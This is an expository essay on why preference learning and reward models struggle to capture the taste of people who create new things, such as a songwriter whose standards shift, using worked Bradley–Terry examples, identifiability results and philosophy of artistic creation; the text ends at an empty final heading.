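# The limits of learning preferences from people who create new things

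## What preference learning assumes about the person

Preference learning means inferring a numerical model of what someone wants from their choices, ratings or edits. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what a good result would be. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the form of preference learning that shapes modern chatbots, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Neither poem is the correct one, so a developer can only ask which one people like better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the mathematics to research that predates chatbots, on how people tell one stimulus from another and how they choose a means of urban transport. A commuter chooses among existing options, such as the bus and the car. People who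 write, paint or compose also create new options, and their idea of what they want may change as they work.

Suppose an AI assistant has offered a songwriter 200 drafts over some months. The songwriter has accepted some and rejected the rest, and the software has fitted a model of the songwriter's taste to those decisions. Most of the accepted drafts are slow, sparse and in a minor key. Now the songwriter wants a song unlike any of the 200, and cannot yet say much more about it than that. The assistant can still write a hundred candidates and rank them, but it is much less clear how useful the ranking would be.

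Commercial tools already work at about this scale. *Profiles and Moodboards*, a release note from the image-generation company Midjourney, sets the minimum for a personal taste profile at 40 ratings and describes the profile as "fairly stable by 200", though 2,000 ratings still improve it. In music, Suno's *Introducing v5.5* (2026) announced My Taste, a feature that learns a user's usual genres, moods and references and applies them whenever the user uses the Magic Wand tool. Suno says the feature learns the moods "you keep coming back to", but the songwriter is trying to avoid those moods for now.

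### From choices to a score

An option is anything the person could pick, such as one of the songwriter's drafts. A comparison is a record that the person preferred one option to another, as when the assistant offers two versions of a verse and the songwriter keeps one. A verdict on a single draft can be treated as a comparison between that draft and no draft. A reward function, written r, assigns every option a number, higher for options the person likes more. Nobody observes these numbers, so training uses only the comparisons to find numbers that would make those comparisons likely.

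The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose draft A has a reward of 2 and draft B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. If offered this pair many times, the songwriter should keep A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 3 raises the figure to 95%, and a gap of zero lowers it to 50%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A draft's reward therefore indicates only how often it would be chosen over other drafts, not whether it is good. Lambert makes a related point about the data, that the "chosen" answer is often merely better than the alternatives shown, so the songwriter may have thought both drafts poor.

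A reward model is trained to score an output by how much a person, or people on average, would prefer it. It is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. A personalised reward model gives scores that depend on who is judging. In training, each comparison adds a penalty of −log P(chosen over rejected). Suppose a songwriter is choosing between drafts A and B, and the model scores A higher by 1. If the songwriter keeps A, the penalty is 0.31. If the songwriter keeps B, the penalty is 1.31, and the next update raises B's score relative to A's.

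Recorded choices are less reliable evidence of preference than the arithmetic implies. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, found that participants readily accepted text they only tangentially agreed with. One recalled that the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". If the songwriter accepted one of the 200 drafts for that reason, it would count as a win like any other. The Bradley–Terry model allows for careless choices by making every choice probabilistic, but it treats carelessness as random scatter around r. A habit of accepting whatever causes least trouble is a systematic bias, so more data of the same kind will not average it away.

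A developer can use a reward model to steer the assistant's output in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the songwriter sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged. The developer can instead train the generator towards higher-scoring drafts, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. In the standard solution that Zeng and colleagues give, the new probability of a draft is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the draft's score and a larger β keeps the generator closer to its original behaviour. Suppose the generator originally produced ballads twenty times as often as spoken-word pieces, and ballads score 2 points higher. With β at 1, training raises that ratio to about 148 to one.

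### What has to be true of the songwriter

Preference learning makes four assumptions about the person. The first is that somebody has supplied the options. This is harmless when a person compares two drafts, because both are on the screen. It becomes a problem when a system learns from what a person makes. A songwriter who writes a bridge is also choosing, from everything they might have written. But the formula for a choice among many options divides by a sum over all the alternatives, and nobody has a list of the bridges the songwriter passed over. Zeng and colleagues name this need for complete information about the options as a limitation of the model.

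Preference learning also assumes that the person's standard stays fixed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) first assumes that any response to a given prompt has a definite utility value. If that includes responses nobody has written yet, the songwriter already has a settled value for the song they cannot describe. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophical critique of the field, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that most alignment methods treat preferences as static, which they find reasonable over short interactions but false in general. Lambert similarly concedes that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, while human preferences drift, possibly even as someone labels a long series of examples.

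The model must also represent whatever the person cares about. In the simplest version, r is a weighted sum of features such as tempo, key and number of voices. Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, a study of personalised music generation, note that methods for learning from limited preference data commonly fix the features beforehand and infer only the weights. Neural-network reward models form their own features, which loosens the assumption but doesn't remove it. Hidaka and colleagues suspect that the difficulty just moves to what the underlying model can recognise and put into words. Their system read and wrote music in ABC notation, a plain-text score format that captures little fine performance detail. If the songwriter accepts drafts because of the way a line drags behind the beat, the score may not record that timing.

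Lastly, preference learning assumes that choosing does not change the chooser. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects this outright, arguing that interaction constructs preferences and that the system therefore helps produce the signals it learns from. Preference construction here means forming a preference while being asked or shown things, rather than reporting one already held. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested a mild form of this. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after getting examples and in 75% after getting an explanation. Any non-empty answer counted, which is a low bar, and the experiment did not establish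 whether the new preferences would last. Still, the results make it hard to hold that participants had all of these preferences beforehand.

A defender of the method can reply that nobody takes the assumptions literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and does not claim that human values are really a single number. This reply is fair and probably sufficient for most purposes, since a person's taste in songs does not usually change from one day to the next. But a local approximation is good near its data, and the songwriter has asked for something further away. How far the approximation extends depends on both the mathematics of extrapolation and the songwriter.

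### Selective and generative taste

The four assumptions fit selective taste well, where a person chooses among given options by a fixed standard. In generative taste, the person uses a standard to produce new options, and producing them changes the standard. Selective taste needs only one reward function r and one set of options. Under generative taste, the songwriter writes a song x at step t, which adds x to the set of options and changes the reward function from r_t to r_(t+1), which depends on both r_t and x. The same person can have both kinds of taste, choosing a snare sound from a library in the morning and reworking their idea of a chorus in the afternoon. Making something new doesn't always involve generative taste. Someone who writes a fortieth jingle to a familiar brief produces a new option without changing their standard.

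So novelty in the work and change in the person can occur separately, and a maker can break the assumptions in four ways. One is to add an option themselves, as when the songwriter writes a waltz that the assistant has never offered. Their standard may not have changed, and r may even score the waltz correctly if they like it for the same reasons they liked the ballads, but the model lacks evidence that they do. Makers do seem to look for options beyond the usual ones. *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* (2026), a study of people making videos with AI, found that the main difficulty at the ideas stage was finding directions that avoid conventional patterns. More suggestions from the AI did not necessarily help, and some participants feared that its common patterns could "pull the original direction off course".

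The standard can also change during the work. The songwriter sets out to write something harsher, hears the first attempt, and realises they want it quiet. *Mylar* (2026), a study of self-curation as a creative practice, treats it as normal for creative intentions to begin vague and take shape through interaction, though theories of creation differ on how this happens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

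A learned model can keep up with taste that changes slowly. *PrefGen* (2025) describes an image generator that divides a user's history into short windows and treats taste as stable within each, so that its generated landscapes follow the user's latest colours and tones. However, the demonstration concerns gradual shifts in visual style, and each window needs data that a songwriter who changed direction this morning has not yet produced. A model may also infer a change in taste where there is none. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) points out that a creator's later feedback may express a stable taste, a commitment to one project, a local correction or a passing reaction. The video-editing system in *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) ties each preference it learns to the intent and visual context behind it, so that a liking for empty space in one kind of shot does not become a general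 rule.

A songwriter who values difference from their own past work presents another problem. Their standard may be "not another one like the last three" for a whole career. The songwriter meets that standard by making a departure, meaning a choice that breaks with the pattern of a maker's own earlier choices. But the value of a song then depends on the songs before it, and a function that scores each draft on its own cannot represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe more generally that reward functions cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, unless the description of the present includes the relevant history. The scores can even move in the wrong direction, because each ballad the songwriter accepts raises the score of the next ballad while making it less welcome to them. One could add distance from earlier work as a feature, but Hidaka and colleagues warn that simply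 maximising such a distance can produce disorder of no value to anyone. A system would therefore have to learn in which direction, and how far, the person wants to go.

Another possibility is that the songwriter cares about a feature the model does not represent. Suppose they accept drafts that leave room to breathe between phrases. Slow songs usually do, so the songwriter's choices look like a preference for slow songs. A fast song with long rests would suit them just as well, but a model that represents tempo and not these pauses would rate it too low. The model would make this error even if the songwriter's taste had not changed and they wanted nothing new, because its description of the songs leaves out the feature they care about.

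All of these cases look alike in the assistant's log, because each time the songwriter throws out the draft with the highest score. But they need different fixes: examples of the new kind of song, more weight on recent choices, a term for resemblance to past work, or a better description of the music. The assistant may also predict poorly when the person has broken none of the assumptions. Hidaka and colleagues replaced human listeners with 16 simulated raters, each with an unchanging scoring rule, such as a tempo of 150 beats per minute or all notes within one octave. A language model wrote pieces, received only the raters' rankings, and tried again for 20 rounds. Over 480 runs it closed an average of 52% of the gap between the starting piece and a perfect score, while a baseline that wrote varied pieces without feedback closed 62%. The language model correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar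 pieces a rater would prefer between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the rule and the information it had; guessing would be right 50% of the time. It mostly failed to infer the raters' preferences, even though those preferences never changed. The experiment used a single language model, and others may do better.

A system can leave the diagnosis to the user. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) presents one Suno model for "when you know what you want" and another, less predictable and more varied, for exploration. Subscribers choose between them, so the system does not have to infer which state a songwriter is in, but the songwriter has to know. How often each of the four happens in real creative work is an open question. A log of accepted and rejected drafts records which draft the maker chose but not why. Asking the maker afterwards may not reveal the reason, because people may lack direct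 access to their own judgements and piece together plausible reasons for them.

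## What past choices can and cannot say about a new option

Suppose that all 200 drafts in the songwriter's log have one singer, the new song has three, and the assistant's model scores songs with a weighted sum of features, including the number of extra singers. That number is zero for every draft in the log, so the feature doesn't affect the difference between any two drafts' scores, whatever its weight. A songwriter who loves vocal harmony and one who can't stand it could leave identical logs, and another 200 drafts with one singer would not help the assistant distinguish them.

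If the unknown weight is w, and familiar features such as tempo and key put the new song 1 point ahead of an old draft, then the two extra singers make the full gap 1 + 2w. Many fitting methods penalise large weights, which pushes a weight to zero when the data contain no information about it. The gap is then 1, and the model predicts that the songwriter will prefer the new song 73% of the time. It would make the same prediction if the songwriter had judged fifty harmonised songs and shown no preference for or against harmony.

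A developer can average over the possible weights instead. Suppose w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If w is 1, the gap is 3 and the probability is 95%. If w is −1, the gap is −1 and the probability is 27%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives about 65%. This is below the 73% for w = 0 because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens towards the top, so a liking for harmony (w = 1) raises the probability by 22 points, while an equal dislike (w = −1) lowers it by 46.

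This can change a ranking. A rival song with one singer and a lead of 0.8 over the same old draft would beat that draft 69% of the time. The harmonised song ranks above this rival on the point estimate but below it on the average, which is 65%. But that average depends on an assumption about w that no verdict in the log supports. With a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, it would be about 56%. The developer could base the standard deviation on how much other people's liking for harmony varies, which is better than guessing, though the songwriter may not resemble those people.

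Features that always varied together cause a similar problem. Suppose every slow draft in the log was sparse, every fast one was dense, and the slow, sparse drafts scored 2 points higher. The weights on slowness and sparseness could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or even 5 and −3, since each pair adds up to 2. Even with plenty of drafts of both kinds, we couldn't tell which pair is right. But the pairs make different predictions about a fast, sparse song, which would tie with a fast, dense one under the first pair, beat it by 2 points under the second, and lose to it by 3 under the third.

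### A songwriter who tires of a style

In the examples so far, the songwriter's taste has stayed fixed while the songs changed. Now suppose the songwriter works in two familiar styles, A and B, and values writing something different from their recent work. Style A is worth 2 − 0.5n, where n is the number of songs they have just written in a row in A. Style B is always worth 0.8. The songwriter picks whichever style is worth more.

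| Songs in A just before | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | A |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | A |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | B |

The song in B ends the run, n returns to zero, and the songwriter repeats A, A, A, B for as long as the rule holds. A static model gives each style one fixed score. The best fit puts A ahead by about 1.1, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 75% chance of A. If the model always predicts the likelier style, it predicts A every time, so it is correct for three songs in four and wrong for every song in B. More data will not help, because the model treats each song in B as noise.

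However, this example is a problem only for static models. A model given the last three songs can learn that B follows three songs in A and that A follows any other sequence. One full cycle contains every case. Such a model can predict a regular departure as well as any other habit.

Learning the pattern doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose instead that A is always worth 1.2, and B is worth 0.5 for each song since the last one in B. The songwriter now wants B more the longer they go without it, rather than tiring of A, but the sequence is still A, A, A, B. The two rules make different predictions if the songwriter tries a new style, C, after three songs in A. Under the first rule, C breaks the run, so A is worth 2 again and the next song is in A. Under the second, the songwriter has gone four songs without B, so B is worth 2 and comes next. A model that had learned either rule could predict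 when the songwriter was due for a change, but not that they would choose C, because B was the only alternative to A in its data.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what someone does, usually by assuming that they act as well as possible by their own standard. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a key issue, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because all behaviour is then equally good. As a rule of thumb, they proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This yields a single answer, but it relies on a preference for wide margins that the researchers chose rather than inferred from the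 behaviour.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data. If a person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover every possible comparison between fragments of behaviour, they determine the reward of everything that can happen. If the person compares only complete sequences, some reward can be shifted from one moment to a neighbouring one without changing any comparison. Comparisons of whole songs may therefore leave it unclear whether the songwriter likes the bridge or the chorus it leads into. Comparisons of fragments would settle this, which matters if the next song is to use the bridge without the chorus.

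Randomness in people's choices helps us measure how strongly they prefer one option to another. If a songwriter keeps draft A over draft B 73% of the time, a logistic choice model puts the gap in value between the drafts at 1, but if the songwriter always keeps A, we learn only that the gap is above zero.

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it does no damage if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in use. Two models that score the bridge differently but rank all the candidate songs alike will recommend the same song. Problems arise when someone learns a reward in one setting and applies it in another. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if very different situations can arise in the two settings, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward depends mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency towards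 some answers when the data allow several. Setting the weight on extra singers to zero was an inductive bias.

These theorems describe the best case. They assume endless data from a person whose choices exactly fit the algorithm's assumptions, and 200 verdicts from a real songwriter meet neither condition. The theorems also allow the reward for each situation to vary independently of the others. A practical model instead assumes that similar songs have similar scores, which allows it to predict scores for songs outside the log. A good fit to past choices does not show that this assumption is true of a particular songwriter.

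More varied observations can narrow down what a person wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if people's choices contain a particular kind of randomness, watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can identify that reward. A developer might therefore learn more about a songwriter's preferences from a lullaby, a jingle and a stadium anthem than from three more ballads. But the songwriter would have to apply the same standard to all three, and people may want different things from a lullaby and an anthem.

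### Telling a preference from a mistake

Even varied choices cannot, by themselves, show what a person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

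Suppose the songwriter always keeps the slowest draft. They may love slow songs and choose well, hate slow songs and always choose as badly as possible, or not care about speed and keep slow drafts out of habit. Each explanation fits every choice in the log and predicts the same future choices. But the explanations differ on what would please the songwriter, which an assistant needs to know before it writes a song on their behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

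A learning algorithm that prefers the simplest explanation would not necessarily rule out the perverse songwriter, even though nobody would take that explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a little extra code, so the perverse songwriter is about as simple as the sensible one. The habitual songwriter, who has no preferences, may be simpler than either. Program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument holds only for reasonable languages, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not fully formalise what counts as reasonable.

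They conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that behaviour alone can't establish. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Treating errors as random, as the Bradley–Terry model does, is one such assumption. It is reasonable, but it matters a lot when someone departs from their past choices, because a slip and a change of direction look the same in the log. Treating the songwriter's own explanation as evidence would be another assumption, though most people would gladly make it.

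### Options nobody has conceived

Economists have a related problem with new products. Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966 that when a new good appears, consumer theory replaces the old utility function with a new one, and even a complete map of preferences among the existing goods "provides absolutely no information about the new preference map" (quoted in Karni and Vierø, 2013, *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*).

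One line of work begins with people who are unsure of their own future taste. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, where a person decides now what they will be able to choose from later. Suppose a songwriter is booking a studio for next month. One studio has a piano, another has a drum machine, and a third has both. In a quiet mood the piano would be worth 3 and the drum machine 1. In a loud mood the piano would be worth 0 and the drum machine 2. In Kreps's representation, the songwriter takes the best instrument available in each mood and adds up the values:

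- piano only: 3 + 0 = 3
- drum machine only: 1 + 2 = 3
- both: 3 + 2 = 5

If a songwriter knew what mood they would be in next month, they would gain nothing from the instrument they liked less. Their willingness to pay more for the third studio is therefore evidence that they are unsure what they will want. Similarly, a songwriter who refuses to delete either of two versions of a song may be giving an assistant useful information without choosing between them.

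Choices between menus do not fully reveal which future preferences a person considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who always prefers a longer menu, and show that two lists of possible future preferences can both explain this even though they share no entries. They obtain an essentially unique list by adding gambles to the menus, such as an even chance of a piano or a drum machine, and by requiring that the person value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Kreps later reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies, because the person need not describe what might change their mind. Even so, the theory covers a piano whose future value is uncertain but not an instrument nobody has thought of, because every item on a menu must already exist as an idea.

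In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) describe how beliefs change when people discover a new possibility. One of their examples is the invention of sound recording, which let people plan for future replays of a performance. Their main rule is that the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a songwriter gives a release a 60% chance of failing and a 40% chance of succeeding, then learns that an advertiser might license the song and gives that a 20% chance. The chances of failing and succeeding become 48% and 32%, still in a ratio of three to two. The songwriter's ranking of gambles on the old outcomes also stays the same.

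The theory does not provide the 20%, and the old preferences do not determine the value of the new outcome. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory does not provide its starting probabilities either. That is true, but an assistant facing an unprecedented option needs the missing numbers more than the old ones. The proportions may also need to change, because learning that advertisers license songs like this one might make ordinary success more likely too. Similarly, in the case of the extra singers, the lead of 1 from familiar features still holds, but the old preferences do not determine w.

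In Karni and Vierø's later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), the decision maker adds "none of the above" to the list of possible outcomes and assigns it a utility, which is high if they are excited about the unknown and low if they fear it. A discovery can shrink their sense of how much remains unknown, as when explorers filled in the map, or increase it, as when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. A songwriter who picks the less predictable of Suno's two models is making a choice about the unknown, and a record of such choices might show how much they enjoy surprises in general. It would not show which surprises they enjoy, because the theory assigns a single utility to everything under "none of the above".

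### What one new song teaches

When the songwriter hears something new, their reaction can change the estimates for things they did not hear. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them. Each good has a value, a bundle is worth the sum of its goods, and the consumer estimates the values from experience by least squares, a standard statistical method. After each bundle, the consumer compares their enjoyment with what they expected and adjusts their estimates to account for the difference. How much each estimate changes depends on which goods they have experienced together. An assistant learning from a songwriter's ratings could use the same calculation.

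One of their numerical examples works well with instruments in place of goods. The songwriter has rated seven pieces: strings, organ, choir and brass each alone, then strings with organ, organ with choir, and choir with brass. They now hear strings alone again and enjoy them 1 point more than the estimates predicted. The formula changes the four estimates as follows:

| Instrument | Change in estimated value |
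|---|---|
| Strings | +0.38 |
| Organ | −0.15 |
| Choir | +0.06 |
| Brass | −0.03 |

If the strings are better than they seemed, they deserve more of the credit for the piece with strings and organ, so the organ deserves less. The choir then deserves more of the credit for the piece it shared with the organ, and so on down the chain. If the songwriter had never heard the strings with any of the others, the same 1-point surprise would not have changed the other three estimates.

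To illustrate this, Della Lena and colleagues treated each of 680 films as a bundle of actors and used box-office earnings to represent enjoyment. Cate Blanchett's appearance in *Thor: Ragnarok* raised the estimate for Samuel L. Jackson and lowered those for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio, though they counted none of the three in its cast. They had to remove Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint because the two appeared in exactly the same films in the data, which made their contributions impossible to separate. The exercise shows how the method behaves but does not test whether people learn this way.

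In their model, the consumer learns all the values only if experience keeps adding information about every good and every combination of goods. If a good eventually disappears from all the bundles, the consumer never fully learns its value. The consumer learns least from bundles of goods that have often appeared together. An assistant that keeps offering slow, sparse ballads because the songwriter accepts them will therefore collect many ratings and learn little from each. The fastest overall way to learn is to try each good alone, equally often. This is easier with groceries than with songs, because a listener can't hear a tempo without notes.

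In this model, the consumer also discovers a taste they already had. If writing the song changes the songwriter's taste, part of the surprise comes from a new preference, and the formula will wrongly treat that part as a correction to an old estimate.

The same arithmetic shows when a prediction about a new song can succeed. For the seven pieces, before the extra hearing of the strings, we can measure uncertainty as the variance of the predicted score, on a scale where the random variation in a single rating has a variance of 1. For strings with organ, which the songwriter has heard, the variance is 0.62. For strings with choir, a new combination, it is 1.29, about twice as much but still small enough to be useful. For a piece with all four instruments, which would be unlike anything in the log, it is 1.14. For a piece with a harp, which the songwriter has never heard, least squares gives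 no prediction.

A model can therefore predict preferences for a new song very different from past ones if the song recombines familiar features and those features contribute separately. Lancaster addressed the problem of new goods similarly, arguing that people value goods for their characteristics and that a new good may combine characteristics they already know. But instruments can clash or complement each other. Della Lena and colleagues allow for this by giving each pair of goods its own weight, which can be estimated only from bundles containing both. The seven pieces provide estimates for all four instruments and three of their six pairs, but not for strings with choir.

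## How a maker's standards form during the work

Least squares can recover a person's taste only if the person already has one. Several philosophers and some design researchers have argued that makers often begin without a standard to consult, and find out what they want by making it. Psychologists who describe creation as trial and error disagree. They think makers come up with ideas more or less blindly and use their taste to choose among them. If so, a preference model could learn that taste while a machine supplied the ideas.

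### Makers who do not yet know what they want

In *The Principles of Art*, Collingwood (1938) contrasted art with craft. A joiner knows a table's specification before making it, and the joiner's skill lies in choosing the means to that end. A poet who makes up verses on a walk, altering each line until it pleases them, has no such specification. Collingwood thought that the poet starts with an excitement they cannot identify. They identify it by writing the poem, and can tell that they have succeeded because a feeling of oppression lifts. The work has a direction from the start, but the poet can't plan the steps because they don't know the end in advance.

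In Collingwood's view, the poet wants "a certain thing", not a thing of a certain kind, so nothing similar will do instead. He distinguishes describing an emotion, which puts it in a class with others, from expressing it, which brings out what is peculiar to it. A weighted sum of features is a description in this sense, because it gives the same score to every song with the same tempo, key and number of voices. If Collingwood is right, two drafts with equal scores could differ in the one respect the songwriter cares about.

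Collingwood thought that perhaps only trifling works of art can be made without any plan. But he also held that no artist proper can set out to write a comedy or a tragedy, since that would mean knowing the emotion before expressing it. Songwriters who accept a commission for a sad song and write a good one look like counterexamples. Collingwood would call the commissioned part craft, which makes his claim true partly by definition. He also thought that the poet has the emotion before knowing what it is. The poet learns what it is by expressing it, and the emotion need not change in the process.

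Vincent Tomas (1958), in *Creativity in Art*, asked how an artist can aim without a target. A rifleman knows what would count as a hit, but an artist does not. *The Creation of Art* (Gaut and Livingston, 2003) summarises the reason, which is that an artist who could envisage the finished work would already have done the creating. Tomas's answer, quoted at length in *Creativity in the Arts* (Glickman, 1976), is that the artist can still tell that some directions are wrong. When the work goes wrong, the artist feels "kicked" and tries something else. Tomas called this critical control.

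The songwriter's rejections carry information even if the songwriter cannot describe the song they want. They carry more if the songwriter can say which part of a draft is wrong. Suppose a song can vary in ten yes-or-no respects and only one of the 1,024 possible versions is acceptable. Rejecting a draft without giving a reason rules out one version, while saying that it shouldn't have drums rules out 512.

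Glickman objects that artists have often gone wrong without feeling any kick, and that two artists can both work as Tomas describes while only one of them creates anything. He argues that "create", like "win", is a verb for an achievement rather than an activity, so only the product can show whether someone has created. This is a good objection to Tomas's definition of creativity, but a weaker one to his description of how a maker steers the work. The missing kicks still matter to anyone who learns from accepted drafts, because a songwriter who doesn't complain may still be going wrong.

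In *On the Creation of Art*, Monroe Beardsley (1965) sorted theories of artistic creation by what controls the work in each. In a propulsive theory, such as Collingwood's, something that exists beforehand drives the process. In a finalistic theory, a goal guides the artist from the start, as when a painter sets out to solve a particular problem. Beardsley rejected both and held that the unfinished work controls what comes next at every point, through the possibilities it opens and the faults the artist notices in it. For example, a song's first line makes some second lines apt and others wrong, and the second line does the same for the third, so the songwriter's goal for the third line did not exist when they wrote the first.

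A goal can emerge during the work even if the maker's standard stays the same. Suppose the songwriter always wants each line to contrast in length with the one before. Nobody can tell in advance how long the fifth line should be, because that depends on the first four. As with the songwriter who tires of a style, a model could learn the rule if it saw what came before.

Donald Schön's 1983 chapter *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* follows Petra, a student designing an elementary school on a slope. Petra had drawn six classrooms, found them too small in scale, and regrouped them into three L shapes. Once she had drawn the Ls, she saw that they also put neighbouring grades side by side and made a space that felt like a home base. Schön points out in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation* (1992) that she had intended only the change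 in scale and liked the other effects when she saw them. A log would record that Petra kept the layout, and a model might attribute all of her approval to its scale.

Petra's teacher, Quist, then set the three Ls down the slope. The ground fell by at most 15 feet, which allowed a step of up to 5 feet between one classroom and the next. Quist noticed that 5 feet was about the height of the tallest child, so each step could shelter a nook. If the drop had been much larger or smaller, the design would have had no nooks to like. A gallery that Petra had treated as a passageway became what Quist called "in a minor way" the major thing. Schön says that the situation "talks back," meaning that the designer makes a move, sees consequences they did not intend, and revises the problem as well as the solution.

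Schön's descriptions could mean that Petra discovered a standard she already held or that her standard changed. In the 1992 paper, he writes that the new layout gave her access to parts of her "appreciative system", the values and norms by which she judges, that she might not otherwise have used. That sounds like discovery, as does Petra's remark that the grouping of grades was what she had wanted educationally anyway. But in *Bringing Design to Software*, Schön describes designers who stop, think back over a project and reframe it to redefine "both means and ends", which sounds like change.

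Philosophers who study the experience of making tend to describe it as discovery. Murayama, in *意図を明確化するとはどういうことか* (roughly, "What is it to clarify an intention?"), observes that artists clarify their intentions as they work, unlike people who stop a cab or shoot at a target. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* adds that creative insights often teach makers something about themselves. But a change of standard might also feel like discovery.

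### Creation as variation and selection

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works much like natural selection. It needs a way to produce variations, a consistent process for selecting among them, and a way to keep the ones selected. Campbell called the variations "blind" because thinkers cannot see in advance which attempt will succeed, not because every variation is equally likely. Any guidance thinkers have comes from earlier rounds of trial and selection. Dean Keith Simonton extended the idea to whole careers in *Origins of Genius* (1999). He argued that creators are poor at telling which of their works will succeed, so their successes tend to come in the periods when they produce most.

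This account suits preference learning well. Campbell's selector acts as a reward function, and his demand for consistency assumes a fixed standard. A generator can supply far more variations than a songwriter could, as in programs that breed images while a person only picks the parents. If one candidate song in 100 would satisfy the songwriter, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one such song, and a batch of 300 has a 95% chance.

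A songwriter who uses a learned model to screen candidate songs still has to find the good ones among those it passes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are good, and the model passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It will pass 90 good songs and 990 bad ones, so the songwriter must listen to about 12 songs, on average, for each one they like, instead of 100. That saves a lot of listening, but only if the model's error rates stay the same for songs unlike those it learned from.

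Schön himself provides some evidence that something stable guides a maker's choices. He and a colleague, Jeanne Bamberger, asked four students to make something they liked with each of three construction kits. One student found that certain connectors made "twisty joints", and Schön remarks that she had to discover these joints before she could know she liked them. Yet he and Bamberger could identify each student's structures without knowing who had built what. Four students on one course are a small sample, and the resemblance might not have lasted. Still, the exercise shows that makers can be surprised by what they like and yet produce work that others recognise as theirs.

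Charles Goodyear's search for a way to vulcanise rubber may be the purest case of selection. He put one substance after another into liquid rubber until he found one that worked. He knew what he needed the rubber to do, so a machine with the same test could have done the searching. Gaut and Livingston report that the philosopher David Novitz denies that Goodyear's achievement was creative, because he reached it by trial and error. Whether or not Novitz is right, a preference model could have helped Goodyear because his test stayed the same from the first substance to the last.

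Quist's nooks are a harder case, because Petra's problem did not mention nooks and a test written at the start would not have looked for them. A defender of selection can reply that Quist already liked sheltered places for children, and the slope happened to have some. But someone can attribute anything a maker ends up liking to an earlier liking. Schön calls this historical revisionism, reading into the start of a process what emerged only at its end, and thinks it is common in artificial intelligence research. His example is a student who learns to find the area of a parallelogram by moving a triangle from one end to the other. Once she has seen the triangle, it is hard to remember that it was not part of the original problem.

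Researchers have used Picasso's dated sketches for *Guernica* to study how the painting developed. In *The Creative Process in Picasso's Guernica Sketches*, Simonton (2007) had judges assess the sketches and found that the sketches did not steadily come closer to the finished painting. Picasso tried ideas, dropped them and sometimes returned to earlier ones, which Simonton took as a sign of blind variation. In *On Structure in the Creative Process*, Robert Weisberg (2004) found more order in the same material, with Picasso working on the overall composition early and on individual figures later. Neither analysis settles whether Picasso's standard changed, because painters backtrack both when they reject ideas that fail a fixed standard and when their standard is changing.

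### Where each account is strongest

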